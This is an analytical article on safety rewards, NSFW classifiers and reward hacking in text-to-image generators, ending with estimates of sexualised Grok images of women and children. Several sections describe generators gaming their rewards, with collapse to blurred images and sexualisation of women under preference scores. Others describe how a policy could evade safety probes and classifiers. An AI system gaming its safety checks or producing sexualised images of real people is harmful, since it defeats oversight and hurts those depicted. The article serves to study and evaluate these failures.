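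The program compares each prompt's embedding, t, with v. If the prompt points away from the safe direction, the program moves the embedding towards safety before calculating the reward:

steered prompt t′ = (t + 0.5 × v) / length of (t + 0.5 × v)

reward = i · t′

Here i is the picture's embedding, and the dot stands for cosine similarity. For other prompts, the reward is i · t, which measures how closely the picture matches the prompt. The generator always receives the original prompt. Given a request for a naked woman, it still generates a picture from that request, but the reward depends on how well the picture matches a tamer version.

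Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 ordinary ones about the number, colour and position of objects. In the main experiments, they generated 16 pictures for each prompt and calculated each picture's advantage within that group. They used clipping and a penalty that they describe as limiting drift from the previous iteration. Such a penalty slows the generator's changes but doesn't keep it close to the original model.

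The abstract reports that inappropriate content fell from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections from 646 to 15. These results come from two versions of the method. The main version uses both safe and unsafe phrases, and the "Unsafe Anchor" version uses only unsafe ones. The table shows both versions on I2P, with NudeNet counting body parts and Q16 detecting inappropriate content. The middle column leaves out feet, bellies and armpits.

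| Generator | All NudeNet detections | Breasts, genitalia and buttocks | Inappropriate content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 48.9% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 31 | 4 | 18.07% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, Unsafe Anchor | 15 | 3 | 33.43% |

A developer can't get both of the results reported in the abstract from one generator. The choice of version hardly matters for nudity, because the versions differ by only one detection when feet, bellies and armpits are excluded. For inappropriate content in general, the main version is clearly better according to Q16.

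Kumar and colleagues report that inappropriate content fell in all seven categories, although their unsafe training prompts were about nudity. In the violence category, it fell from 46.3% to 17.33%. They see this as evidence that the training generalises. But their safe phrases include "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", so the reward also covered violence. A broader change in the pictures may also have contributed. On ordinary captions, the FID, which measures how far a set of pictures is from real photographs, rose from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this rise to training on generated pictures. Because the pictures changed, Q16 may make different errors on the new ones than on the old ones.

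### Whether the direction avoids a classifier's faults

For an unsafe prompt, the reward formula can be rewritten as:

reward = (i · t + 0.5 × i · v) / length of (t + 0.5 × v)

The denominator is the same for every picture made from one prompt, so it has no real effect when the program compares pictures within a group. The comparison depends on the match with the original prompt plus half of i · v, which measures how far the picture points in the safe direction. This second term is a safety classifier of the same kind as Q16 and the Stable Diffusion checker.

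Matching the unsafe prompt also still raises the reward. Suppose the prompt asks for a naked woman on a beach. A nude picture with a match of 0.30 and a safety score of −0.10 gets 0.25 from the top line of the formula. A picture of a clothed woman on the same beach, with a match of 0.25 and a safety score of 0.08, gets 0.29, which is higher. If its match were only 0.20, it would get 0.24, which is lower than the nude picture's score. Training makes the generator safer only if the gain in the safety score outweighs the loss in prompt matching.

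Defining the reward with phrases avoids labelling thousands of pictures, so the reward doesn't inherit gaps or mistakes from a labelled NSFW dataset. Anyone can also read and change the phrases.

However, the direction depends on what the underlying model learned from its own data, so it could share the LAION detector's bias against pictures of women. Counting the women and men in the generator's pictures before and after training would show whether that bias had affected them. Phrases such as "no nudity" may also work badly if the model responds to "nudity" and ignores "no".

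The choice of safety phrases can have a large effect on the generator. GenEval tests whether pictures show the right objects, colours and positions. The unmodified generator scored 42.08% on it, and Kumar and colleagues' main version scored 47.83%, but a version that used a more varied set of safety phrases from ChatGPT scored 10.8%. Part of the main version's gain probably comes from its ordinary training prompts, which resemble those in GenEval. A generator trained only on the nudity prompts scored 44.12%.

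The direction worked better than some other rewards that Kumar and colleagues tried. The table shows the average unsafe score that NudeNet gave images generated from nudity prompts, along with two measures of quality, prompt match (higher is better) and FID (lower is better).

| Training reward | Average unsafe score | Prompt match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
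| SafeCLIP, 7,000 ordinary prompts | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| SafeCLIP with a penalty from LLaVA | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| Penalty for matching unsafe prompts | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Safe direction | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

SafeCLIP rewards pictures for matching ordinary prompts and penalises them for matching unsafe ones. The generator trained only on the penalty produced blurred, structureless pictures that matched no prompt. Its unsafe score of 0.018 would look excellent if reported alone. This is a more extreme case of the problem Han and Li hoped to prevent with their alignment reward.

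The safe direction had the lowest unsafe score without this collapse, which is good evidence that it is a more useful reward than the others in the table. This doesn't show that it avoids the faults of classifiers in general. The 18.07% score came from Q16, which also uses CLIP embeddings and may share some of the reward's mistakes, so an evaluator that doesn't rely on CLIP would be a stronger test.

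### Training on fixed pairs

Developers can also train a generator on safe and unsafe pictures prepared in advance. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a method first called SafetyDPO, starts with 723 harmful concepts. For each concept, a language model writes unsafe prompts and then rewrites them without the harmful part. The generator makes a picture from each version, which gives pairs of similar pictures. The researchers made 23,690 pairs and trained on 15,690 of them.

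The training method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't need a separate reward. For each pair, it minimises:

−log σ(β × [gain on the safe picture − gain on the unsafe picture])

The gain is how much better the new model removes noise from a picture than the original model. β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training makes the safe picture more likely and the unsafe one less likely, even when the prompt asks for the unsafe one. A second term does the same for the safe prompt, so the generator continues to follow harmless requests.

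These pictures get their labels from the prompts, not from a classifier, so the generator can't learn to exploit a classifier. But an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. Q16 and NudeNet flagged only 51% of the pictures that unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the unsafe test prompts. The classifiers probably missed some unsafe pictures, but if many of the unflagged ones were harmless, the training pairs must also contain many harmless pictures labelled "unsafe".

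Fixed pairs also keep training close to pictures that the original generator could already make. Fan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can move a generator to very different pictures, where a classifier is least reliable. But, as Kumar and colleagues argue, fixed pairs can't correct new kinds of unsafe picture that appear as the generator changes.

AlignGuard lowered the share of flagged pictures on I2P from 36% to 11% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 35% to 12% for version 2.1. However, other teams' NudeNet counts show no clear reduction in nudity for version 2.1. Kumar and colleagues counted 425 exposed body parts on I2P after AlignGuard training, and Han and Li counted 485 for the unmodified generator. Han and Li's counts tend to be higher. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they found 810 and Kumar and colleagues found 646. Adjusting for this difference would reduce the 485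 to about 390, slightly below AlignGuard's 425. The drop in flagged pictures and the lack of a clear drop in nudity could both be real, because most of I2P concerns content other than nudity.

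## Whether the gains survive a different judge

A generator trained on a classifier's score will usually get a better score from that classifier, whether its pictures have become safer or only harder to flag. To tell the difference, researchers can score its pictures with a held-out judge, a classifier not used in the training, and then ask people to label a sample.

Suppose training an image generator on NudeNet's scores cuts the share of flagged pictures from 40% to 5%. If the generator now draws clothes, another nudity detector should also find far fewer nudes. If the generator has only learned to add a colour tint that confuses NudeNet, the other detector may still flag nearly 40%. A drop under both detectors is good evidence that the generator draws fewer nudes, but not proof, because the tint could confuse both. The tint wouldn't hide a naked body from a person, so human labels are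 a stronger test.

The held-out judge also has to measure the same kind of content as the reward. Training an image generator to avoid nudity would hardly change how often a violence detector flags its images, even if the training worked perfectly.

### A safety reward graded by Q16

Eungyeol Han and Jong-Seok Lee ran a test of this kind in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*. (They are not the Han and Li who developed ForceForget.) They left the generator unchanged and trained a small add-on network, called a policy, that corrects the picture while the generator is still removing noise. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy acts at nine of the 50 steps. The program compares the generator's noise estimate for the user's prompt with its estimate for a prompt about unsafe content, and picks out the part that the two have in common. It then subtracts some of that part:

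corrected estimate = usual estimate − 3 × a × shared unsafe part

The policy sets only the number a, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). Its reward depends on a combined score from two detectors:

unsafe score = 0.4 × NudeNet score + 0.6 × OpenAI moderation score

Running both detectors on every half-finished picture would be slow, so Han and Lee trained another small network, the probe, to predict the combined score from the generator's internal data. They reward the policy when the probe's score falls, and penalize it for strong corrections and for moving the picture far from its original course. Both detectors score the finished picture directly, and the policy also gets a reward if the picture is attractive and matches the prompt.

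The paper's main results use the same combined score and count a picture as unsafe if its score exceeds 0.5. NudeNet can contribute at most 0.4, so even a nude that it detects with certainty counts as safe unless the moderation service scores the picture above about 0.17. As a check, Han and Lee also graded the pictures with Q16, which was not part of the reward.

The table shows the share of pictures flagged by the training judges (the combined score) and by Q16. The ordinary prompts come straight from I2P, and the adversarial ones are versions of them designed to get past safety measures.

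| Stable Diffusion version, prompts | Unmodified: training judges | Unmodified: Q16 | SAFREE: training judges | SAFREE: Q16 | Trained policy: training judges | Trained policy: Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, ordinary | 41% | 43% | 21% | 23% | 21% | 20% |
| 1.5, adversarial | 49% | 51% | 20% | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| 2.0, ordinary | 42% | 44% | 20% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| 2.0, adversarial | 47% | 49% | 22% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
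| 3.0, ordinary | 44% | 45% | 23% | 22% | 23% | 22% |
| 3.0, adversarial | 52% | 53% | 23% | 21% | 19% | 18% |

On ordinary prompts for version 1.5, the policy cut the rate from 41% to 21% under the training judges, NudeNet and the moderation service, and from 43% to 20% under Q16. If the policy had only learned to fool the training judges, the rate under Q16 should have stayed much closer to 43%.

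The policy's lead over SAFREE is small, and on ordinary prompts for version 3.0 it has no lead under either judge. Averaged over the six rows, the lead is 1.7 percentage points under the training judges and 3.2 under Q16. If the policy had gamed its training judges, its lead would normally shrink under a new one. But each rate for ordinary prompts comes from only 647 pictures, so chance typically shifts the difference between two such rates by about two points. Han and Lee report that the lead is statistically significant, but they tested the training score, not Q16's. They also give two different rates for the policy under the training judges on ordinary prompts for version 1.5, 21% in the main results and 19% in a later comparison.

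### Limits of the Q16 check

For versions 1.5 and 2.0, Q16's rate is exactly two percentage points higher than the training judges' rate in all 24 comparisons covering the unmodified generator and five rival methods on both kinds of prompt. Han and Lee attribute the differences to the judges' different thresholds and coverage, but those would normally produce differences of varying size, as they did when Kil and colleagues re-scored pictures with several judges. The uniform gap needs an explanation before anyone relies on these figures. The planned release of the code and stored moderation scores should help others repeat the check.

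The paper also leaves unclear how the moderation service scored the pictures. It calls the service "text-moderation-latest", which is OpenAI's name for an older model that accepts only text, though this may be a slip.

Even if the figures are right, Q16 is poor at detecting nudity, flagging fewer than 6% of the generated nudes in Liu and colleagues' test. If the policy had learned to generate nudity that NudeNet misses, Q16 would probably have missed most of it too. Q16 is more informative about violent and shocking pictures, but the paper combines Q16's results for all seven I2P categories. Q16 also isn't entirely independent of the reward, because Q16 and the reward for attractive, well-matched pictures both rely on CLIP.

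Han and Lee trained on 1,400 I2P prompts and tested on 647 others from the same collection, which makes the test easier. Testing on prompts from a different source would better show whether the policy works in general.

The policy also had little room to game its reward. It sets only nine numbers per picture on version 1.5, and each correction steers the picture away from the generator's own representation of unsafe content. A fully retrained generator could much more easily learn to exploit the reward by making oddly coloured nudes. The results, which include no human grading, are therefore evidence against gross gaming by this policy, but only weak evidence about methods such as ForceForget, which change the generator.

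### The probe after training

The probe was trained on 5,000 runs of the unmodified generator, but the policy changes the half-finished pictures that the probe scores. If these changes made the probe inaccurate, the policy could be rewarded for exploiting the probe's errors.

Of the pictures that the two detectors scored as unsafe, the probe missed 4% on unmodified runs and 6% on runs with the trained policy. Its score for ranking unsafe pictures above safe ones fell from 0.96 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The policy evidently did not make the probe disagree much more with the detectors. But Han and Lee did not compare the probe with human judgments, so a probe that made all the same mistakes as the detectors would pass this test. They acknowledge that the probe inherits the detectors' blind spots.

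The researchers had more success when they deliberately searched for gaps, looking for small changes to half-finished pictures that would make the final picture unsafe while keeping the probe's score low. The probe then missed 13% of the unsafe pictures, and Q16 flagged 31% of the results. When the search also accounted for the policy's corrections, these figures rose to 17% and 35%.

### Other generators trained on NSFW scores

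ForceForget's results also come from a held-out judge, because Han and Li graded it with NudeNet but trained it with a different classifier.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies a similar reward to FLUX.1 Schnell, a newer kind of generator. The reward includes an NSFW detector's "neutral" and "sensitive" scores and CLIP's measure of how well the picture matches a version of the prompt without nudity. According to the paper, training on the detector alone would make the generator overfit and lose its ability to produce unrelated pictures. Attacks designed to bring the nudity back succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the best of three rival methods.

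Prompt matching also improved, from 31.33 for the unmodified generator to 32.57. This gain is less impressive because CLIP both measured it and supplied part of the reward.

Human checks can miss gaming if they cover only flagged pictures. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports that 10 of the 16 pictures NudeNet flagged for female genitalia showed them. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) also describes false flags, such as for an exposed anus that was not in the picture. Checks like these can show that a generator is safer than its score suggests, but not that it is less safe.

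### No demonstrated case of a gamed safety classifier

No published experiment appears to show that training on a safety classifier taught a generator to make unsafe pictures that score as safe. In the nearest case, Kumar and colleagues penalized a generator for matching unsafe prompts, which led to blurred pictures that were useless but not harmful.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because held-out classifiers can share the reward's mistakes and people rarely check unflagged pictures. Such a check can be small. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of a trained generator's 1,000 pictures, and people label a random 200 of the other 950. If they find no unsafe pictures, probably no more than 1.5% of the unflagged pictures, or about 14, are unsafe. If they find 40, about 190 of the unflagged pictures are probably unsafe. Assuming the flags are correct, the true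 unsafe rate would then be about 24%, rather than the 5% the classifier flagged. Labelling pictures from several stages of training would show when the gap between the two rates appeared.

### Reward hacking with other image scores

Evidence of reward hacking is much better for generators that learn from scores for attractiveness or accuracy. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro separately on three rewards: the preference score HPS, an object detector that checks for the requested objects, and a VLM that judges whether the picture matches the prompt. They also trained it on HPS and the object detector together.

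Each reward, used alone, mainly improved scores of its own kind. HPS led to vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. The object detector and the VLM led to simple scenes that centred on the requested objects and scored lower for attractiveness. Physical errors appeared under every reward, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

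To test whether the rewards penalised such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one flawed and one flawless picture for the same prompt. HPS scored the flawless picture higher in 108 pairs and lower in 94, which is close to chance. The object detector scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs. The rewards mostly neither penalised nor favoured the errors, so some of the errors may be side effects of the training.

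The table shows how GPT-4o, which was not used in training, scored the larger version of Janus-Pro. ArtifactReward is an additional reward that penalises visible errors.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| VLM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
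| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. Adding the object detector more than reversed that loss, although the researchers still saw over-saturated colours. On the smaller version of Janus-Pro, each of these rewards improved all three scores, so the same reward can help a weak generator but harm a stronger one.

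Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP's prompt-matching score alone and tracked other scores. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, and two scores for human preference had barely changed. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but the preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%, a decline that a check at step 200 would have missed.

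They attribute part of the problem to giving every prompt the same target, even though the best achievable score varies between prompts. A safety reward could have the same fault. An accurate medical drawing of a breast examination can't get as low an NSFW score as a mountain landscape, so training that pushes both scores towards zero may eventually remove the breast from the drawing.

### Countermeasures

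ArtifactReward is the probability that a small VLM answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic errors. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example pictures and an automatic search to find good wording for the question. ArtifactReward scored the flawless picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. As the table shows, adding it to the combined reward made the pictures more realistic but less attractive according to GPT-4o, perhaps because their colours became less vivid.

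Ba and colleagues recommend counting how many pictures improve on every score at once, because a rise in one average can hide a fall in another. Even with their own training method, only 17.1% of pictures improved on all four scores, although human raters preferred its pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tested safeguards on FLUX.2, a recent open generator. They trained their preference reward on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people choose between two generated pictures. When they trained the generator on this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but even the best version won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator. As training went on, the pictures increasingly left out things the prompts asked for.

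The researchers then added a checklist for each prompt, with an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a logo is round. For prompts that left little freedom, they also penalised unrequested additions. The win rate, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, rose to 64.2%.

To find the remaining exploits, Ban and colleagues looked through 205 failures. The two main patterns were garbled text that nobody had requested and photorealistic pictures where the prompt specified another style. They wrote a detector question for each pattern. When they rewarded pictures for passing the detectors, the win rate was only 52.6%, perhaps because this gave the generator another score to exploit. The win rate was 63.5% when they instead used the detectors as a veto, which takes away any positive preference reward from a picture with a detected exploit but adds nothing for a picture without one.

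Training with the veto did not improve on the 64.2% win rate from training without detectors. However, averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the veto raised the win rate to 66.0%.

This final generator's win rate was 66.0% with Gemini as the judge and 57.2% with GPT-5.4. Gemini had also been used to choose the best saved versions. In live votes on Arena, the generator's rating was 69 points higher than the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons under the usual rating formula. People therefore preferred the new pictures, but by less than Gemini's win rate implied. These voters used the same website as the people whose votes trained the reward, so the result may not hold for other users.

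A safety team could use a veto in the same way. If a detector found that the requested person was missing, for example, the picture would get no reward for its low NSFW score. But Ban and colleagues could write their detectors only because they had looked at the failures first, so a safety team would have to look at pictures that its classifier had passed.

### Preference rewards and pictures of women

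Rewards for attractive pictures can also make pictures more sexual. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this without retraining any generator. To raise the reward, they adjusted a picture's initial random noise over 100 rounds, and then compared the first picture with the last. The prompts asked for full-body photos of women and men, many in everyday situations such as riding a bike or eating pizza.

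The researchers used an NSFW classifier from the company Freepik and counted every picture that it rated above "neutral". They also measured how much bare skin was visible:

skin exposure = area of body skin / area of body skin, face, clothing and hair

PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated pictures, had the largest effect. Optimising for it raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, women lost clothes or appeared in sexualised poses that the prompt had not specified.

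The NSFW figures alone could exaggerate the gender gap, because some classifiers flag women more readily than men. Comparing pictures before and after optimisation removes a bias that stays constant, but not one that grows as more skin becomes visible. The skin measure is a useful second check because it separates skin from clothes without rating how sexual the picture is, and it shows a similar gap.

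It is debatable whether this counts as reward hacking. If the people whose choices trained PickScore preferred sexualised pictures of women, the score may reflect their preferences accurately. Either way, a developer who trains for preference after safety training could undo some of the safety gains. A single reward can also combine safety and preference, as Han and Lee's does by rewarding pictures for a high LAION attractiveness score. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising such a score on one generator also raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men.

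Preference rewards can also change who appears in the pictures. In another test, Abdel Magid and colleagues chose starting noise that produced people of a particular race and gender, but used prompts that mentioned only an occupation and its setting. They classified the people by comparing the pictures' CLIP embeddings with those of portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender. Optimising for HPS turned 89.2% of the pictures of people who were not White into pictures of people classified as White. Another preference model, ImageReward, did the same to 76.1% of them, and also turned more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

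Fewer pictures of women would also mean fewer flags from a detector with a gender bias, such as LAION's. Kumar and colleagues built their safety reward on a version of HPS, so the reward may also change who appears in the pictures.

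## Evidence from released models and live services

In the training experiments described so far, researchers altered the generators themselves and used fixed lists of prompts. Companies have also used classifiers to choose training data for models they released publicly, and outside researchers have used them to count sexualised pictures on a live service. These cases involve far more pictures, and real users wrote the requests on the live service. But several things often changed at once, so it is harder to tell what caused a result.

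### Stable Diffusion 2.0's strict filter

Stability AI used LAION's detector to remove adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. The model card for the next version, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the cut-off as 0.1, far below the 0.5 that the detector's developers recommended. The oil painting from the first section, which scored 0.6, would be removed at either cut-off, but a picture that scores 0.15, which the detector rates as probably safe, would be removed only at 0.1.

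According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to stop people from generating either images of children or pornographic images, because a model that could do both was too dangerous. The company had reason to be so strict, since missing a pornographic image is much worse for that purpose than losing a harmless one.

The filter removed a lot of harmless pictures. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its new dataset had greatly improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. But the filter had "dramatically" reduced the number of people in the data, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The release notes give no figures and don't separate women from men. Most of the lost pictures of people were probably of women, given the gender bias that Leu and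 colleagues' audit found in this detector.

Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks. To make it, the company trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps on data with the 0.1 cut-off, then for 155,000 steps with a cut-off of 0.98. (In each step, the program adjusts the network slightly using a batch of images.) The second cut-off removes only images that the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe. The painting would stay in the data, and so would a pornographic photograph with a score of 0.95.

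Stability AI said the new filter still removed adult content but had fewer false positives. However, the higher threshold also let through any unsafe pictures with scores in the same range as the former false positives, and Stability AI didn't say in the release notes how many there were.

On I2P, Han and Li used NudeNet to count exposed body parts and found 810 for version 1.4 and 485 for version 2.1, a 40% drop. The two versions differ in too many ways to credit the filter with the difference.

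Version 2 also has a new text encoder, the part of the generator that interprets the prompt. Users had to learn new ways to prompt it, but the I2P prompts were written for version 1. Fortune attributes the greater difficulty of generating celebrities to the new encoder, not to the filter. If a prompt for a nude picture of an actress stops working, either the encoder or the filter could be responsible. A generator that is worse at drawing people will also show fewer exposed body parts of every kind, including the feet and bellies in Han and Li's counts.

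The count of 485 also doesn't measure the effect of the strict filter, because version 2.1 finished its training on the loosely filtered data. Schramowski and colleagues found much less nudity with version 2.0, but they used other prompts and counted pictures instead of body parts. Isolating the filter's effect would require training the same generator twice and changing only the filter.

### DALL·E 2's filter and the missing women

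OpenAI tested how filtering training data affects a generator's output before it released DALL·E 2, and described the test in a 2022 post about the model's training data. It trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. OpenAI found that the filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. The post doesn't include the size of the reduction or how OpenAI measured it.

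The filter consisted of OpenAI's own classifiers for sexual and violent images. The company started with a few hundred examples of each category, then looked for the pictures that would improve the classifiers most. To reduce false positives, it set the threshold low enough for the classifier to catch nearly everything unsafe, and had people label the flagged pictures, most of which were harmless. To reduce misses, it trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, found unsafe pictures that these versions tended to miss, and had people label similar pictures from the full collection.

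For the final filter, OpenAI again chose a threshold that favoured catching unsafe images over keeping safe ones. It argued that developers can teach a model new things later but can't easily make it forget what it has learned. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's policy, so its precision was below 50%.

These losses were uneven. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered generator produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often, that the classifiers may be biased, or both. The company's later *DALL·E 3 System Card* also mentions sexualised images of women in the data and biases that the filtering classifier may have learned.

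To measure the effect on a larger scale, OpenAI counted words in the captions of its training images. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That shift seems too small to explain why women nearly disappeared from the pictures of chief executives. The filter may have removed many more women from some contexts than from others, or the generator may have exaggerated a small imbalance. An average over all captions can't distinguish between these explanations.

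OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a dataset with equal numbers of each. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining pictures, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

For real pictures, nobody has to choose the groups by hand. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, after drawing equally from both. The weight of each picture is then:

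weight = probability that it came from the unfiltered data / probability that it came from the filtered data

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Pictures like it were evidently more common before filtering. OpenAI used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, because a more powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of recognising broad groups that had become rarer.

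With the new weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, one up and one down. It isn't clear which word became more common, because OpenAI lists the two in a different order from its earlier figures. A generator that OpenAI trained further with these weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had found bias. OpenAI doesn't report the share of women in either generator's pictures.

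Reweighting can only give more weight to pictures that survived the filter. If the filter removed nearly all photographs of women breastfeeding, giving more weight to photographs of women in offices would restore the number of women but would not bring back the breastfeeding photographs. The method also aims only to restore the balance that existed before filtering, so the generator would still draw more men than women for "a ceo".

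### Estimates of sexualised images from Grok

Developers make filtering decisions before release, but harm after release also depends on what people ask for. One large example involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on the social network X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account to change it, and Grok then posted the result publicly.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

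No outsider could look through millions of Grok's images by hand, so the best-known estimates of what they show all depend on automatic labels. The most widely quoted estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the people in it were, with an F1 score of 95%.

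The model labelled 12,995 of the images as sexualised, or 65%. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table in which CCDH scales this up to 3,002,712 images. That figure is far more precise than the method allows. Sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or about 30,000 images, but the model's labelling errors could change the estimate by much more.

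Even if the F1 score of 95% applies fully to these images, the total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million. A model with that score could find every sexualised image but be wrong about nearly 10% of its flags, which would make the true share about 59%. It could also be right about every flag but miss nearly 10% of the sexualised images, which would make the true share 72%. The whole range still supports CCDH's main finding that Grok made millions of images that met its definition.

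The definition of a sexualized image is broad. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes it as covering sexual positions, angles or situations, sexual fluids, and anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". It includes both an ordinary picture of a swimmer and a picture of a woman wearing only transparent tape.

Other teams used different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One detected women, and the other classified the image as sexual or not. The team then checked a selection by hand. Their article links to Grounding DINO, an open object detector, and to OpenAI's moderation service.

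Bouchaud (2026) used a small version of Google's Gemini to check whether people in Grok's images wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reports that Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%.

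| Estimate | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December – 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

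All four estimates are high and they come from different models, so it is very unlikely that a single classifier's mistakes created the problem. The differences between the estimates are harder to interpret because the dates, definitions and models all vary. If Oh's two figures describe the same day, they imply a total of about 7,900 images an hour. Conger and colleagues' total works out at more than 20,000 an hour, so Oh may have seen only part of what Grok posted.

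The human checks were also limited. Bouchaud examined 100 images and wrote that they confirmed the model's percentages. A sample that small leaves a share near 53% uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The percentages could also have matched because the model's false flags and misses cancelled out.

### Images of children

CCDH checked its results for children more thoroughly by having people review every image the model had flagged as a sexualised image of a child. They kept 101, or 0.5% of the sample. This review removes the clearest false positives but can't find children whom the model had classified as adults. Scaling up from the sample gives about 23,000 images, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

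Bouchaud's model classified 2% of Grok's images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, including people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud looked through these images and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the 20,000 sampled. That is less than a third of CCDH's share, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Grok's users may have made more such requests in January, after most of the period Bouchaud studied, or the two teams may have used different criteria for clothing or for teenagers who could be adults.

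A sexualised image under these definitions isn't necessarily illegal. On 8 January, Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies child abuse images in Britain, had found clearly illegal images on the dark web that Grok had allegedly made, but none from Grok on X. This is consistent with CCDH's count of children, which includes pictures in bikinis, so the 23,000 can't be read as a count of images that meet the legal definition of child abuse material.

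### Before and after X's restrictions

Around 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that it would stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The company declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered The New York Times' questions about the estimates.

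*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which reports AI Forensics' continued measurements, found that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A drop this large is hard to explain by classifier errors, unless the images changed in a way that caused the classifier to mislabel them. But it doesn't show which safeguard worked. The drop came before X announced its technical restrictions, although X could have introduced some of them before the announcement.

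The people using Grok had also changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and almost all of them afterwards. If paying users ask for different things, the share of revealing pictures could change even if the filter stayed the same. A laboratory test avoids this problem by giving the old and new versions the same prompts.

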